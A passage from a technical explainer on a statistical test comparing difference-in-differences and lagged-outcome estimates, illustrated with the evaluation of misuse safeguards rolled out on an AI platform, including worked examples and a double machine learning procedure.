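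$$E\big[E[Y_1 - Y_0 \mid Y_0, D=0] \mid D=1\big] = E[Y_1 - Y_0 \mid D=0].$$

The left side is the matched controls' average change and the right side is the change among all untreated units, so the condition is $\theta = 0$.

In June 2024 Huber and Eva-Maria Oeß rewrote the paper under a new title, *A Joint Test of Unconfoundedness and Common Trends*. The new version starts from the two estimates of the effect and tests whether they agree. Leaving out covariates, write $\mu(y)$ for average later misuse among untreated units that started at $y$, and $m$ for the average change among all untreated units. The statistic is then

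$$\theta = E[\mu(Y_0) - Y_0 - m \mid D=1].$$

Since $\mu(y) - y = c(y)$ and $m = E[c(Y_0) \mid D=0]$, this equals the April quantity. An evaluator following either paper would get −4 in the example.

What changed is the conclusion an evaluator may draw from it. To get from matched controls to parallel trends, the April version needs an assumption that it calls common trends across matched groups:

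$$E[c(Y_0) \mid D=1] = E[Y_1(0) - Y_0(0) \mid D=1].$$

In words, the matched controls changed by as much, on average, as the treated units would have without the safeguard. Adding the treated units' average pre-period misuse to both sides gives

$$E[\mu(Y_0) \mid D=1] = E[Y_1(0) \mid D=1],$$

which is exactly what lagged-outcome adjustment needs in order to be right. Full unconfoundedness implies it. So the April version had already relied on unconfoundedness, at least on average, and took it for granted while it tested parallel trends.

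Huber and Oeß instead put both assumptions into the null hypothesis, the claim that the test can reject. If −4 is too far from zero to be noise, then on the April reading parallel trends failed and the DiD estimate of −11 is wrong. On the June reading, at least one of −11 and −7 is wrong, and we can't tell which from theta alone. The June claim is weaker but easier to defend, because an evaluator rarely has better grounds for unconfoundedness than for parallel trends.

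The *Journal of Applied Econometrics* has since published the joint test. The abstract calls it an overidentification test, meaning that it checks whether different ways of estimating the same number from the data agree. The published version applies the test to four cases instead of the June draft's five, and it rejects in two, as it did in the draft.

*When Do Treatment Changes Identify Causal Effects?* (Huber, November 2026) extends the same idea to methods that compare units by how much their treatment changed. Under certain restrictions on how treatment evolves, these methods should give the same estimate as DiD and lagged-outcome adjustment, so a disagreement again counts as evidence against the assumptions. The added methods don't help with the first rollout of a safeguard, because no unit had the safeguard beforehand, so the change in treatment is the same as the treatment itself.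 They could be useful later, for example if a company tightens a filter by different amounts in regions that already have it.

### A shortcut: slope times baseline gap

Often the evaluator can get theta from a regression and a subtraction. Suppose the untreated units' average change is a straight-line function of their past misuse, $c(y) = a + by$. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
\theta &= \big(a + b\,E[Y_0 \mid D=1]\big) - \big(a + b\,E[Y_0 \mid D=0]\big) \\
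&= b \times \big(E[Y_0 \mid D=1] - E[Y_0 \mid D=0]\big).
\end{aligned}$$

Theta is the baseline gap times the slope from regressing the controls' change on their past outcome. In the example, the change goes from +4 at 10 flags to −6 at 50 flags, so the slope is −10/40 = −0.25. The gap is 16, so theta is 16 × (−0.25) = −4. The formula is exact here because a straight line always fits two points.

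Ding and Li regress the later outcome, rather than the change, on the past outcome. Their coefficient is the slope above plus 1, which is 0.75 in the example. They show that the formula holds exactly in any sample if the evaluator adjusts for the lagged outcome with a linear regression on the untreated units.

Two of their datasets show how much the slope matters. The first comes from a study of fast-food restaurants in New Jersey, which raised its minimum wage in 1992, and neighbouring Pennsylvania, which did not. Before the rise, the New Jersey restaurants averaged 17.289 full-time-equivalent employees and the Pennsylvania ones 20.299, a gap of −3.01. The coefficient on past employment is 0.288, so the slope of the change is 0.288 − 1 = −0.712, and theta is −0.712 × −3.01 = 2.14. The estimated effect of the higher minimum wage is 2.446 additional employees per restaurant with DiD and 0.302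 with lagged-outcome adjustment. The difference is statistically significant at the 5% level.

In the other dataset, some German electoral districts received disaster aid after the Elbe flood of 2002, and the outcome is the Social Democrats' share of the vote. The flooded districts had quite different past vote shares from the others. But the coefficient on the past vote share is 1.002, so the slope of the change in vote share on the past share is almost zero. DiD gives an effect of 7.144 percentage points, and lagged-outcome adjustment gives 7.160.

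The shortcut can mislead when the relationship isn't a straight line. Suppose accounts start at 10, 30 or 50 flags, and untreated accounts at those levels change by 0, +5 and −5. The untreated accounts are split 60%, 20% and 20% across the three levels, and the treated accounts 20%, 40% and 40%. The average change is zero both for all untreated accounts and for the matched controls, so theta is zero. But a straight line fitted to the untreated accounts has a slope of about −0.08, and the gap in average starting flags is 12, so the shortcut estimates theta at about −0.9.

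A regression produces a slope even when the treated and untreated units' past misuse levels don't overlap. In the earlier fraud example, where the company started with the fifteen worst regions, the evaluator could fit a line to the other twenty-five and extend it to the higher fraud levels of those fifteen. Theta would then depend on how regions with little fraud behaved and on the guess that the line continues. Before relying on the formula, it helps to plot the untreated units' changes against their past misuse and mark the treated units' starting levels.

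### Without a baseline gap the test always passes

If the baseline gap is zero, slope times gap is zero whatever the slope. If treated and untreated units have the same distribution of pre-period misuse, theta is zero even when the relationship is curved. In that case, every weight in step 1 is 1, so the matched controls are the whole untreated group and step 2 compares that group with itself.

Suppose the treated accounts had also been 80% low-misuse and 20% high-misuse, and that a fraud ring targeted them in March. Without the filter, their misuse would have risen by 12, compared with 2 in the untreated accounts. Parallel trends would be violated by 10, and the DiD estimate would be off by the same amount. Theta would still be zero because it doesn't include the treated accounts' trend, so passing the test in this case would be no evidence for parallel trends.

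The test can also detect little when the gap between the groups' past averages is small. Ding and Li's third dataset covers 1,986 stretches of road in Pennsylvania, 331 of which got rumble strips between 2008 and 2012. The other 1,655 were chosen partly because their past crash counts resembled those of the treated roads. Among these controls, past crashes were strongly related to the change that followed. Control roads with no crashes in 2008 averaged about 0.37 in 2012, while those with two crashes fell to an average of 0.67. But the two groups' 2008 averages were close, at about 0.42 for the treated roads and 0.47 for the controls. Lagged-outcome adjustment implies that the treated roads would have averaged 0.438 crashes without the strips, and DiD implies 0.395, so theta is only about 0.04. An evaluator who picks control regions for their similar misuse rates before running the test removes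 most of what it could detect.

Such similarity helps when estimating the effect, though. In *Beyond Parallel Trends*, Callaway, Dyal and colleagues (2025) recommend looking for untreated groups whose pre-period outcomes have the same distribution as the treated group's. Comparing later averages with such a group gives the effect on the treated under parallel trends, under unconfoundedness, or under the assumptions of changes-in-changes. Changes-in-changes is a relative of DiD that finds where a treated unit's past outcome would rank among the untreated and assigns it the later outcome at that rank. With such a group, the evaluator doesn't have to choose between these methods. But the fraud ring would bias all of them by the same 10 flags.

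## What a pass or a rejection means

Theta is the DiD estimate minus the lagged-outcome estimate. Each estimate equals the effect on the treated plus some error, so the effect cancels and

$$\theta = \text{error of DiD} - \text{error of lagged-outcome adjustment}.$$

DiD has no error if parallel trends hold, and lagged-outcome adjustment has none if unconfoundedness holds. A rejection means that the two errors differ, so at least one of them isn't zero. A pass means that they are about equal, which could mean that both are zero or that both are, say, 10 flags. To say more, the evaluator has to know how the company decided who would get the safeguard first.

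### Four rollout rules

The table gives one rule for each combination of the two assumptions. In every row, the treated units start with more misuse than the untreated units (a baseline gap).

| How the company set the order | Parallel trends | Unconfoundedness | Theta |
|---|---|---|---|
| By last month's misuse, and spikes don't fade | Holds | Holds | Zero |
| By law or language, which go with lasting differences in misuse | Holds | Fails | Not zero |
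| By last month's misuse, and spikes fade | Fails | Holds | Not zero |
| By a forecast of where misuse is about to rise | Fails | Fails | Usually not zero |

Suppose a law makes the company start in one country, where misuse has been high for years. Compare two accounts with 50 flags in February, one in that country and one elsewhere. In the high-misuse country, 50 flags may be an ordinary month. The account elsewhere is more likely to have had an unusually bad month, so its misuse will probably fall further, which makes it a poor stand-in for the treated account. Unconfoundedness therefore fails. Parallel trends can still hold, because good and bad months average out within each country. (This assumes that the law has nothing to do with how misuse was changing.)

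If the company instead favours accounts with high February counts, and only chance or staff capacity determines which accounts with the same count are treated, then unconfoundedness holds. But many of the treated accounts were having a bad month that would have passed anyway, so the parallel trends assumption fails.

Both methods can fail when a team uses a forecast to decide who gets the safeguard. For example, if the security team hears of a planned fraud campaign and protects the likely targets, neither the targets' past misuse nor the trend elsewhere shows what would have happened to them without the safeguard.

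A random order would satisfy both assumptions, but it leaves no baseline gap on average and so gives the test nothing to work with.

### Why high readings fade

Very high or very low measurements tend to come just before more ordinary ones. This is regression to the mean, and it explains how the test can reject when parallel trends hold exactly. Suppose misuse without the safeguard is the sum of a period effect, a fixed unit effect and a passing shock:

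$$Y_t(0) = \alpha_t + U + V_t, \qquad V_1 = \rho V_0 + W.$$

Here $\rho$ is the shock's persistence, the share of it that remains in the later period, and $W$ is new and unpredictable. Each unit's change is then

$$Y_1(0) - Y_0(0) = (\alpha_1 - \alpha_0) - (1-\rho)V_0 + W.$$

If selection depends only on $U$, the shocks $V_0$ and $W$ average to zero in both groups. Without the safeguard, both groups would then change by $\alpha_1 - \alpha_0$, so parallel trends hold.

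The test, however, sorts untreated units by $Y_0$, which contains $V_0$. Units with high readings have, on average, high shocks. Let $\lambda$ be the passing shocks' share of the variance of pre-period misuse among the controls, and let $\bar y$ be the controls' average. If $U$ and $V_0$ are independent and normally distributed among the controls, then

$$E[V_0 \mid Y_0 = y, D=0] = \lambda\,(y - \bar y).$$

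Substituting this into the equation for the change gives

$$c(y) = (\alpha_1 - \alpha_0) - (1-\rho)\lambda\,(y - \bar y),$$

a straight line with slope $-(1-\rho)\lambda$. Theta is this slope times the baseline gap.

The developer accounts in the previous section fit this formula. Untreated accounts averaged 18 flags in February, and their average rose by 2. Suppose temporary shocks make up a quarter of the variance and are gone by April, so $\lambda = 0.25$ and $\rho = 0$. An account with 50 flags is 32 above average and should lose 8 of them, so its expected change is 2 − 8 = −6. An account with 10 flags is 8 below average and should recover 2, so its expected change is 2 + 2 = +4. These match the changes in the example, so theta is again −4, even though parallel trends hold, the DiD estimate of −11 is correct, and the lagged-outcome estimate of −7 is wrong.

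Without normality, a regression line through the controls still has a slope of $-(1-\rho)\lambda$, but $c(y)$ itself may be curved. If most accounts are steady and a few are persistent heavy misusers, a very high reading probably comes from a heavy misuser and fades less than the line predicts. Normality also has to hold among the controls alone. If a company treats every account with $U$ above some cutoff, the distribution of $U$ among the controls is cut off at the top and is no longer normal.

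Counting noise acts as a shock with no persistence. Suppose each unit is a group of accounts with 20,000 conversations a month, and an average of 50 per 100,000 conversations are fraudulent. A typical group then has 10 cases, with a standard deviation from chance alone of about 3 cases, or 16 per 100,000. If the groups' underlying rates also have a standard deviation of 16, half the variance is noise and the slope is at least as steep as −0.5, provided that any real shocks fade too. Larger groups reduce this noise but not shocks to a whole region, which need separate treatment.

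A random walk, in which $\rho = 1$, is the other extreme. Each period's shock carries over in full and a new one adds to it. A high reading is then no more likely to fall than a low one, so the slope is zero and the test passes. The German vote shares in Ding and Li's data behaved almost like this. Misuse probably lies in between, and less of each shock remains when measurements are further apart. If 90% of a shock survives each month, 81% survives from February to April but only 28% survives a year.

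Matching on past outcomes before running DiD amounts to lagged-outcome adjustment and raises the same problem. *Confounding and Regression Adjustment in Difference-in-Differences* (2019) points to cases where such matching reduces bias and cases where it creates bias. *Constructing a More Closely Matched Control Group in a Difference-in-Differences Analysis* (2020) advises against matching on pre-period outcomes, which gave more biased estimates than not matching in its simulation, but that advice is too general. *Benefits and costs of matching prior to a Difference in Differences analysis* (2022) links the benefit of matching to the reliability of the pre-period outcome, meaning how well it reflects units' lasting traits. It also shows that matching introduces bias if parallel trends held to begin with.

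### When safeguards go first where misuse has just spiked

Now suppose the company chose the developer accounts by their February flags. The data are the same, but this time treated and untreated accounts with 50 flags do not differ on average. The matched controls are then a good substitute for the treated accounts, and parallel trends fail by exactly theta. The rejection is correct, and so is the lagged-outcome estimate of −7.

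So the same table supports opposite conclusions depending on how the company chose the rollout order, which the misuse figures don't show. If the evaluator knows that the order depended only on February misuse, a rejection is straightforward evidence against parallel trends, but the evaluator can then use lagged-outcome adjustment and doesn't need DiD. The test is most useful to someone who is unsure how the order was chosen, but that person can't tell whether a rejection discredits the DiD estimate or the lagged-outcome estimate.

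The sign of theta helps a little. When safeguards go first to high-misuse units, regression to the mean pushes theta below zero, because it makes high-misuse controls fall relative to the others. A clearly positive theta means that high-misuse controls rose more than low-misuse ones despite this effect. In that case lasting differences in misuse are probably growing, and parallel trends fail whether the company chose units by their lasting level of misuse or by last month's count. Unfortunately, we should expect a negative theta, which is ambiguous.

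Selection on a recent spike or dip has a long history in economics. People who enter job-training programmes, for example, tend to have had a dip in earnings shortly before. Marx, Tamer and Tang (2023), in *Parallel Trends and Dynamic Choices*, note that one reason is that the US Department of Labor had instructions to enrol unemployed workers. Bonhomme (2025), in *Back to Feedback*, argues that such feedback, where past outcomes influence later treatment, is likely in many DiD studies, and that most of them assume there is none.

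Even if a company chooses whole regions, a scam that hits an entire region can affect the rollout order, because it raises the regional figure the company looks at. The company might reply that no single account's bad month could have affected the order. Individual bad months do average out over a region, but Bonhomme doesn't find this kind of argument fully convincing.

It helps to know when the company chose the rollout order, because older figures lead to a smaller error. Suppose half of any spike survives each month, and the company starts with regions where misuse was 8 flags above normal in the month it used to decide. If that month was February, misuse would still be 2 flags above normal in April, and the DiD estimate would include a fall of 6 flags that would have happened without the safeguard. If it was December, misuse would be 2 flags above normal in February and 0.5 in April,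 so the error would be 1.5 flags. The error would be even smaller if the company had fixed the order a year ahead.

### Which rules are compatible with parallel trends

Ghanem, Sant'Anna and Wüthrich (2022) show in *Selection and parallel trends* that parallel trends hold for every way of using the decision-maker's information to choose which units to treat if, and only if, the average change without treatment is the same for every value of that information. The condition is necessary because, if some values predicted a smaller change than others, the decision-maker could treat only units with below-average expected changes, which would break parallel trends.

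If a company chose units by lasting traits, such as language or customer type, the average change must not depend on those traits. Temporary shocks can fade at any speed without violating this condition. The condition fails if misuse grows in proportion to its level, because misuse then rises more in units with a high lasting level.

If a company used last month's misuse to schedule the rollout, parallel trends is much less likely to hold. It requires each unit's expected future misuse without the safeguard to equal its current misuse, apart from a shift common to all units, as in a random walk. The same is true if the company used anything else it knew in advance about the temporary shocks.

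Companies may also introduce a safeguard first where they expect it to prevent the most misuse. Parallel trends then hold only if the trend in misuse without the safeguard is unrelated to the size of the safeguard's effect. This is hard to believe if companies can foresee surges in misuse, since a safeguard has more to prevent where misuse is about to rise.

If any rule could have selected the units that get the safeguard, parallel trends are guaranteed only if every unit would change by exactly the same amount without it. An evaluator can check this among the controls and will almost certainly find that it's false.

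These conditions cover all rules that use the same information. A particular rule can still satisfy parallel trends by coincidence, but few evaluators would want to rely on that. In an example constructed by Ghanem and colleagues, it happens only at a few exact combinations of how much the decision-maker values the future and how shocks persist.

Their analysis also gives another way to read theta. Suppose a fraction $r$ of every unit's distance from the average carries over to the next period, whatever caused the distance. Then

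$$\text{error of DiD} = (r-1)\times\text{baseline gap} + \text{error from selecting on later shocks}.$$

If the controls' carry-over rate is the right value for $r$, the first term is the slope-times-gap formula for theta. Theta then estimates an error in DiD, because the whole gap fades. In the model with a fixed unit effect, part of the gap lasts, so the same slope could appear when DiD had no error. Ghanem and colleagues consider the controls' rate a useful benchmark where unconfoundedness is plausible, and they suggest trying a range of values for $r$.

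Their job-training data show that both estimates can be wrong. The data combine 185 participants from an experiment with 15,992 non-participants from outside it, so the experiment's estimate, a gain of $1,794 in yearly earnings, can serve as the benchmark. In 1975 the participants earned $12,119 less than the comparison group. In the comparison group, 0.695 of a person's distance from average earnings carried over to 1978, so theta is (0.695 − 1) × (−12,119), or about $3,700. DiD gives a gain of $3,621, roughly $1,800 too high. Subtracting theta from that gives the linear lagged-outcome estimate, about −$75, which is roughly $1,900 too low. Neither assumption held, and because the errors run in opposite directions, theta equals the sum of their sizes.

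A smaller baseline gap makes these errors matter less. In the Medicaid example, weighted by population, the expanding states had 53.7 fewer deaths per 100,000 than the others before the expansion. If the carry-over rate were 0.9 rather than 1, DiD would be off by 5.4 deaths per 100,000, twice the size of the estimated effect of −2.6. After adjustment for covariates such as poverty and unemployment, the gap is only 3.5, and the same departure shifts the estimate by less than half a death per 100,000. The test still can't rule out that states' decisions to expand depended on later shocks.

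### Yes-or-no flags force a rejection

Many safeguards have a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether the detector flagged an account that month. An unflagged account can't improve and a flagged one can't get worse. Among the controls, let $p$ be the share of unflagged accounts that become flagged and $q$ the share of flagged accounts that clear. The average change is then $+p$ for accounts that start unflagged and $-q$ for accounts that start flagged. The slope-times-gap formula is exact here, so

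$$\theta = -(p+q)\times\text{baseline gap}.$$

This is zero only if the baseline gap is zero or no control account ever changes status. Otherwise, the test will reject given enough accounts.

Suppose the detector flags 2% of control accounts in both February and April, so the control group has no overall trend. Of the control accounts flagged in February, 60% are clear by April. These make up 1.2% of all control accounts, and they are replaced by an equal number of newly flagged accounts, about 1.22% of those that were clear in February. The detector flagged 5% of treated accounts in February, so the baseline gap is 3 percentage points and theta is −(0.60 + 0.0122) × 3, or about −1.8 points.

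If the controls are reweighted so that 5% start with a flag, about 3.2% end with one. Under parallel trends, 5% of the treated accounts would still have had a flag in April without the safeguard. This could well be true if the treated group contains more long-term offenders, but it would be false if the company had picked accounts because of their February flags. The test rejects in both cases, so with this outcome the evaluator learns nothing from a rejection that they couldn't have worked out from the baseline gap.

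Marx, Tamer and Tang look at the extreme case of selection on a yes-or-no outcome, in which everyone without a job enters training and nobody else does. Without training, the people who enrolled could only have stayed jobless or found work, while the others could only have kept or lost their jobs. The average changes can be equal only if nobody's status would have changed. (Here the matched-control test isn't even possible, because no untreated person was jobless beforehand.)

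A similar result holds for decision-makers who learn from past outcomes. If the model includes people who would choose treatment after one of two possible past results and decline it after the other, parallel trends hold only if those people's untreated outcomes never change and the average trend is zero. A company that reorders its rollout each month based on an updated forecast is in much the same position.

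Counts with many zeros cause nearly the same problem. Accounts with zero fraud attempts can only stay at zero or rise, so if total misuse is flat, accounts that start above zero must fall on average. Suppose 97% of control accounts made no attempts in February and the other 3% averaged two. If the accounts that started at zero average 0.03 attempts by April and there is no overall trend, the others must have fallen by an average of 0.97. If 6% of treated accounts made attempts in February, again averaging two, the matched controls change by 0.94 × 0.03 − 0.06 × 0.97 = −0.03 attempts per account. The baseline gap is 0.06, so theta is half the gap in size even though misuse among the controls has no overall trend.

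Unlike with flags, the test could in principle pass if misuse is rising, because heavy misusers could then add as many attempts, on average, as accounts that start at zero. But when misuse is rare, a rejection is likely, so it is better to run the test on rates for groups of accounts.

### What a pass can miss

The version of *A Joint Test of Unconfoundedness and Common Trends* that Huber wrote alone in 2024 contains a theorem about what the controls can reveal. It assumes a baseline gap and a no-cancellation condition known as causal faithfulness, under which variables with a causal connection also show a statistical one. The theorem then says that these two statements are equivalent:

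- Among untreated units, the average change is the same at every level of pre-period misuse.
- Parallel trends hold, and in the whole population the average change without treatment is unrelated to pre-period misuse.

Huber proves it by contradiction. Suppose the second statement is true but the change varies with past misuse among the controls. Then looking only at the controls must have created the relationship. That can happen when treatment is a collider, a variable that depends on two others, because selecting on a collider makes the other two appear related. The baseline gap already connects treatment with past misuse, so treatment must also be connected with the trend. Later misuse can't cause an earlier treatment decision, so treatment and trend must share a common cause, which violates parallel trends. In the other direction, any violation of the second statement involves a causal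 connection that must show up among the controls, assuming effects don't cancel each other out.

The theorem requires $c(y)$ to be flat, which is a stricter condition than $\theta = 0$. In the previous section's example with changes of 0, +5 and −5, $\theta$ was zero although $c(y)$ was not flat. An evaluator can test flatness directly by checking whether leaving out February misuse worsens predictions of the controls' change.

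Cancellation is a practical worry. In the model with fixed effects and passing shocks, suppose again that the passing shocks make up a quarter of the variance and are gone by April. Suppose also that the lasting part of each account's misuse grows by a third, as it might while a scam spreads. Growth adds 1/3 × 0.75 = 0.25 to the slope among the controls and regression to the mean subtracts 0.25, so the slope is zero and the test passes. But if the company chose accounts by their lasting level and the baseline gap is 16, misuse in the treated accounts would have risen by 16/3, or about 5.3 flags, more than in the others without the safeguard. DiD and lagged-outcome adjustment are both off by that amount. Exact cancellation is unlikely, but partial cancellation is likely whenever misuse is growing, and a theta close to zero is hard to tell from noise.

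Even without cancellation, the trace that the theorem promises can be faint. Imagine 1,000 accounts with 10 flags and 1,000 with 50. A fraud ring is about to add 20 flags to a tenth of the accounts at each level, and nothing else will change. The company has some idea of the targets:

| February flags | Targets that get the filter | Other accounts that get it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 of 100 | 180 of 900 |
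| 50 | 90 of 100 | 540 of 900 |

Of the 870 treated accounts, 150 are targets, compared with 50 of the 1,130 controls. Without the filter, the treated accounts would have risen by about 2.6 flags more than the controls, and this difference is the error in DiD. Targets are also unevenly spread among the controls, making up 5.3% of those that started at 10 flags and 2.7% of those that started at 50, so the low-misuse controls rise slightly more. But theta is only −0.2, which is less than a tenth the size of the violation and has the opposite sign.

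If the company had protected all of the ring's targets, no control would be a target, every control's misuse would stay the same, and theta would be exactly zero. Theta contains no later outcome from any treated unit, so an event that reaches only treated units can't change it. This is true whatever the size of the baseline gap, and whether the company foresaw the event or it happened by chance after the rollout. To find such events, the evaluator has to look at other records, such as incident reports from the treated regions and the security team's reasons for starting there.

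## Running the test with double machine learning

The calculations so far used only February misuse, but accounts also differ in age, language, product tier and usage, and any of these can affect how misuse changes. Suppose that, without the safeguard, misuse would rise by 10 flags per account in new accounts (those less than six months old) and stay the same in older ones. If 60% of the treated accounts and 20% of the untreated ones are new, average misuse would rise by 6 flags in the treated group and 2 in the untreated group. The parallel trends assumption would then fail by 4 flags overall, even though it holds exactly within each age group.

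The two assumptions in *A Joint Test of Unconfoundedness and Common Trends* therefore allow for covariates, written $X$. Parallel trends have to hold among units with the same $X$, and unconfoundedness among units with the same $X$ and the same past outcome. Theta becomes

$$\theta = E[\mu(X,Y_0) - Y_0 - m(X) \mid D=1],$$

where $\mu(X,Y_0)$ is the average later misuse of untreated units with those covariates and that past misuse, and $m(X)$ is the average change among untreated units with those covariates. Because the formula averages $m(X)$ over the treated accounts, the untreated trend in the example becomes 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = +6, which is the right comparison.

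### Why ordinary regression may not be enough

With one or two covariates, an evaluator can use a table or a linear regression. With 20 languages, four product tiers and five age bands, there are 400 kinds of account, and a sample of 2,000 accounts has five of each on average. A regression with one coefficient per language, tier and age band assumes that being new adds the same amount to misuse in every language and tier. Adding a coefficient for every combination removes that assumption, but the regression then estimates hundreds of coefficients from a few accounts each and mostly fits noise.

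Machine learning methods handle many covariates by simplifying the model. Lasso, for example, is a regression whose penalty on coefficient size sets many coefficients to zero. It may drop a covariate that only modestly predicts misuse, even if that covariate strongly predicts which accounts got the safeguard. The estimate is then biased, and the usual standard error does not reflect this bias.

Double machine learning fits the adjustment models with machine learning while keeping the standard error of theta valid. It estimates theta with a formula in which small errors in those models have little effect on the result. It also uses cross-fitting, which means fitting the models on one part of the data and applying them to another, then rotating the parts.

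### The doubly robust formula

The formula uses four fitted functions, two for each estimate of the effect:

| | DiD side, without past misuse | Lagged-outcome side, with past misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome model, fitted to untreated units | $m(X)$, the expected change | $\mu(X,Y_0)$, the expected later misuse |
| Propensity score, fitted to all units | $\pi(X)$ | $p(X,Y_0)$ |

Huber and Oeß combine them as follows:

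$$\begin{aligned}
\theta = {} & E\left[\frac{D}{\Pr(D=1)}\big\{\mu(X,Y_0) - Y_0 - m(X)\big\}\right] \\
& + E\left[\frac{1-D}{\Pr(D=1)}\cdot\frac{p(X,Y_0)}{1-p(X,Y_0)}\big\{Y_1 - \mu(X,Y_0)\big\}\right] \\
& - E\left[\frac{1-D}{\Pr(D=1)}\cdot\frac{\pi(X)}{1-\pi(X)}\big\{Y_1 - Y_0 - m(X)\big\}\right].
\end{aligned}$$

The first line covers only the treated accounts, because $D$ is zero for the others. It is the average difference between two predictions of each treated account's change, one made with its February misuse and one without. If both outcome models are correct, this line alone equals theta.

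The second line covers the untreated units and corrects errors in $\mu$. The term $Y_1 - \mu(X,Y_0)$ is an untreated account's April misuse minus the model's prediction. The fraction in front is the odds of treatment, the same weight used to create the matched controls, so errors count most for the kinds of account that are common among the treated. The third line corrects errors in $m$ the same way, with a minus sign because $m$ is subtracted in the first line.

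The developer accounts illustrate the correction. They have no covariates, so $m$ is 2, and $\mu$ is 14 for accounts that start at 10 flags and 44 for accounts that start at 50. The first line gives 0.4 × (14 − 10 − 2) + 0.6 × (44 − 50 − 2) = −4, as before.

Suppose the outcome model wrongly predicts that high-misuse accounts will stay at 50. The first line gives −0.4. But the prediction is 6 flags too high for each of the 200 untreated high-misuse accounts. Each of these accounts has a weight of 3, so together they make up 600 of the total weight of 1,000, and the second line adds 0.6 × (−6) = −3.6. The total is again −4.

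### Why small errors nearly cancel

If the weights are wrong as well, the correction is imperfect. With a weight of 2.7 instead of 3, the second line adds −3.24 and the total is −3.64, which is off by 0.36. In general, write $w$ for the true odds $p/(1-p)$ and put hats on fitted functions. The error on the lagged-outcome side is then

$$E\left[\frac{1-D}{\Pr(D=1)}\,(\hat w - w)(\mu - \hat\mu)\right].$$

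This error is an average of products, so it is zero if either the propensity score or the outcome model is correct, a property called double robustness. The DiD side has a similar error with $\pi$ and $m$ in place of $p$ and $\mu$. The test therefore needs at least one correct function on each side. If both functions on either side are wrong, $\theta$ can differ from zero even when parallel trends and unconfoundedness hold, and the test may reject because of poor modelling.

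No machine learning model is exactly correct, so the more important property is that the product of two small errors is much smaller than either error. In the example, a weight that was off by 10% reduced a miss of 3.6 flags to 0.36. If the outcome model had been too high by 0.6 flags instead of 6, the remaining miss would have been only 0.036. This property is called Neyman orthogonality. It means that slightly changing any of the four functions from its true form has no first-order effect on the expected value of the formula. Huber and Oeß prove this by showing that the derivative is zero.

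The models therefore improve fast enough with more data if the typical error of each fitted function shrinks faster than $n^{-1/4}$, one divided by the fourth root of the number of units. Sixteen times as much data should then more than halve the error. The product of two such errors shrinks faster than $n^{-1/2}$, the rate at which sampling noise shrinks, so in large samples the modelling error is negligible next to the noise. The outcome model's error can shrink more slowly if the error of the propensity score on the same side shrinks fast enough to compensate.

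Lasso, random forests, boosting and neural networks can reach this rate under certain conditions. For lasso, the main condition is that a few covariates account for most of the predictive power. An evaluator can't verify the rate from one dataset, and with only forty regions the estimation errors could still be large even if the rate holds, since $40^{-1/4}$ is about 0.4. For a sample that small, the weighted averages or the slope-times-gap formula with one or two covariates is a better choice.

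### The algorithm

1. Split the units at random into $K$ equal parts, called folds.
2. Set one fold aside and fit the four functions on the others.
3. Use the fitted functions to predict $\mu$, $m$, $p$ and $\pi$ for every unit in the fold set aside.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each fold, then stack the predictions so that every unit has all four.
5. Drop units with extreme propensity scores.
6. Normalise the weights, so that the treated units' weights add up to one and so does each of the two sets of weights for the untreated units.
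7. Calculate each unit's contribution to the formula and average the contributions to get the estimate $\hat\theta$.
8. Divide the standard deviation of the contributions by $\sqrt n$ to get the standard error.
9. Divide $\hat\theta$ by its standard error and compare the result with the standard normal distribution. A value beyond ±1.96 rejects at the 5% level.

If theta is estimated at −4 with a standard error of 1.5, for example, the ratio is −2.67 and the p-value is about 0.008.

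Setting a fold aside ensures that the model is evaluated on accounts it was not fitted to. A flexible model that had memorised the April figures of the untreated accounts would predict them almost perfectly, so $Y_1 - \mu$ would be close to zero and the second line would correct almost nothing, however badly the model predicted for the treated accounts.

Normalising matters because fitted odds rarely add up to the correct total. With the wrong weight of 2.7, the untreated accounts' weights add up to 800 × 0.5 + 200 × 2.7 = 940 instead of 1,000, so Step 6 scales them up.

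The standard error in step 8 treats units as independent, which accounts in the same region usually aren't.

### Learner and folds

The learner is the method that fits the four functions. Lasso is fast and works well when effects are roughly additive. However, it fits a straight-line relationship with February misuse unless the evaluator adds squared terms or categories, so it can mislead in the same way as the slope-times-gap shortcut. Random forests average many decision trees and can fit a curve, but they need more data. An ensemble combines several learners, weighting each by how well it predicts.

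Lasso also shrinks coefficients towards zero, which matters for this test in particular. In the developer example, the true coefficient of later misuse on past misuse is 0.75. If the penalty shrinks it to 0.70, the model overstates regression to the mean, and with a baseline gap of 16 the first line of the formula gives −4.8 instead of −4. How well the second line corrects this depends on the propensity score. In an appendix, Huber and Oeß give a version that models the change in misuse instead of its later level. Shrinkage then pulls the slope of −0.25 towards zero, so the first line is biased towards passing the test. The two versions agree in large samples, so a clear difference between them suggests that the models fit poorly.

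Using more folds leaves more data for fitting (75% with four folds, 90% with ten) but takes longer to run. The number of treated units may matter more than the total number of units. If only 40 accounts got the safeguard, four folds leave about 30 of them for fitting each propensity score. In a small sample, the result can depend on the random split, so it is worth repeating the test with several splits and reporting the median estimate and the range.

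### Overlap and trimming

With covariates, overlap means that every combination of covariates and past misuse found among treated units also occurs among untreated units. Propensity scores close to one suggest that overlap is weak. An untreated account with a score of 0.95 has odds of treatment of 19, and one with a score of 0.99 has odds of 99, so a few unusual accounts can determine the result. Trimming drops units with such scores. Huber and Oeß drop those with scores at or above 0.99 in their simulations.

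The evaluator has to drop the same units from both estimates, since otherwise they describe different groups and theta is no longer a test of the assumptions. The score that includes past misuse usually causes more of the trimming. A treated account with 90 flags may match many untreated accounts on age, language and tier but have more flags than any untreated account.

Scores near zero do no harm, since the weights are then also close to zero. Fitted scores can also look better than the true ones because they are less extreme. If the company treated every account with more than 40 flags and no others, the true scores are all zero or one, but a heavily penalised model may still predict scores such as 0.3 and 0.7. A plain plot of February misuse in the two groups should therefore accompany a histogram of fitted scores.

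### Covariates the safeguard cannot have changed

Covariates should be measured before the safeguard starts. Suppose a filter drives some misusers away, which lowers their usage in April, after it starts. An evaluator who compares accounts with equal April usage removes part of the filter's effect, and also compares treated accounts that stayed active despite the filter with untreated accounts that never faced it. Using February usage, from before the filter, avoids these problems unless users had already reacted to an announcement.

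The evaluator also can't include a covariate that determines who gets the safeguard. If a company starts with all English-speaking accounts, language predicts treatment perfectly and no treated account has an untreated counterpart with the same language. Close proxies, such as billing currency in a rollout by country, cause the same problem. Leaving these covariates out restores overlap only on those that remain, and the evaluator then has to assume that, without the safeguard, misuse would have changed in the same way among English-speaking accounts as among the others.

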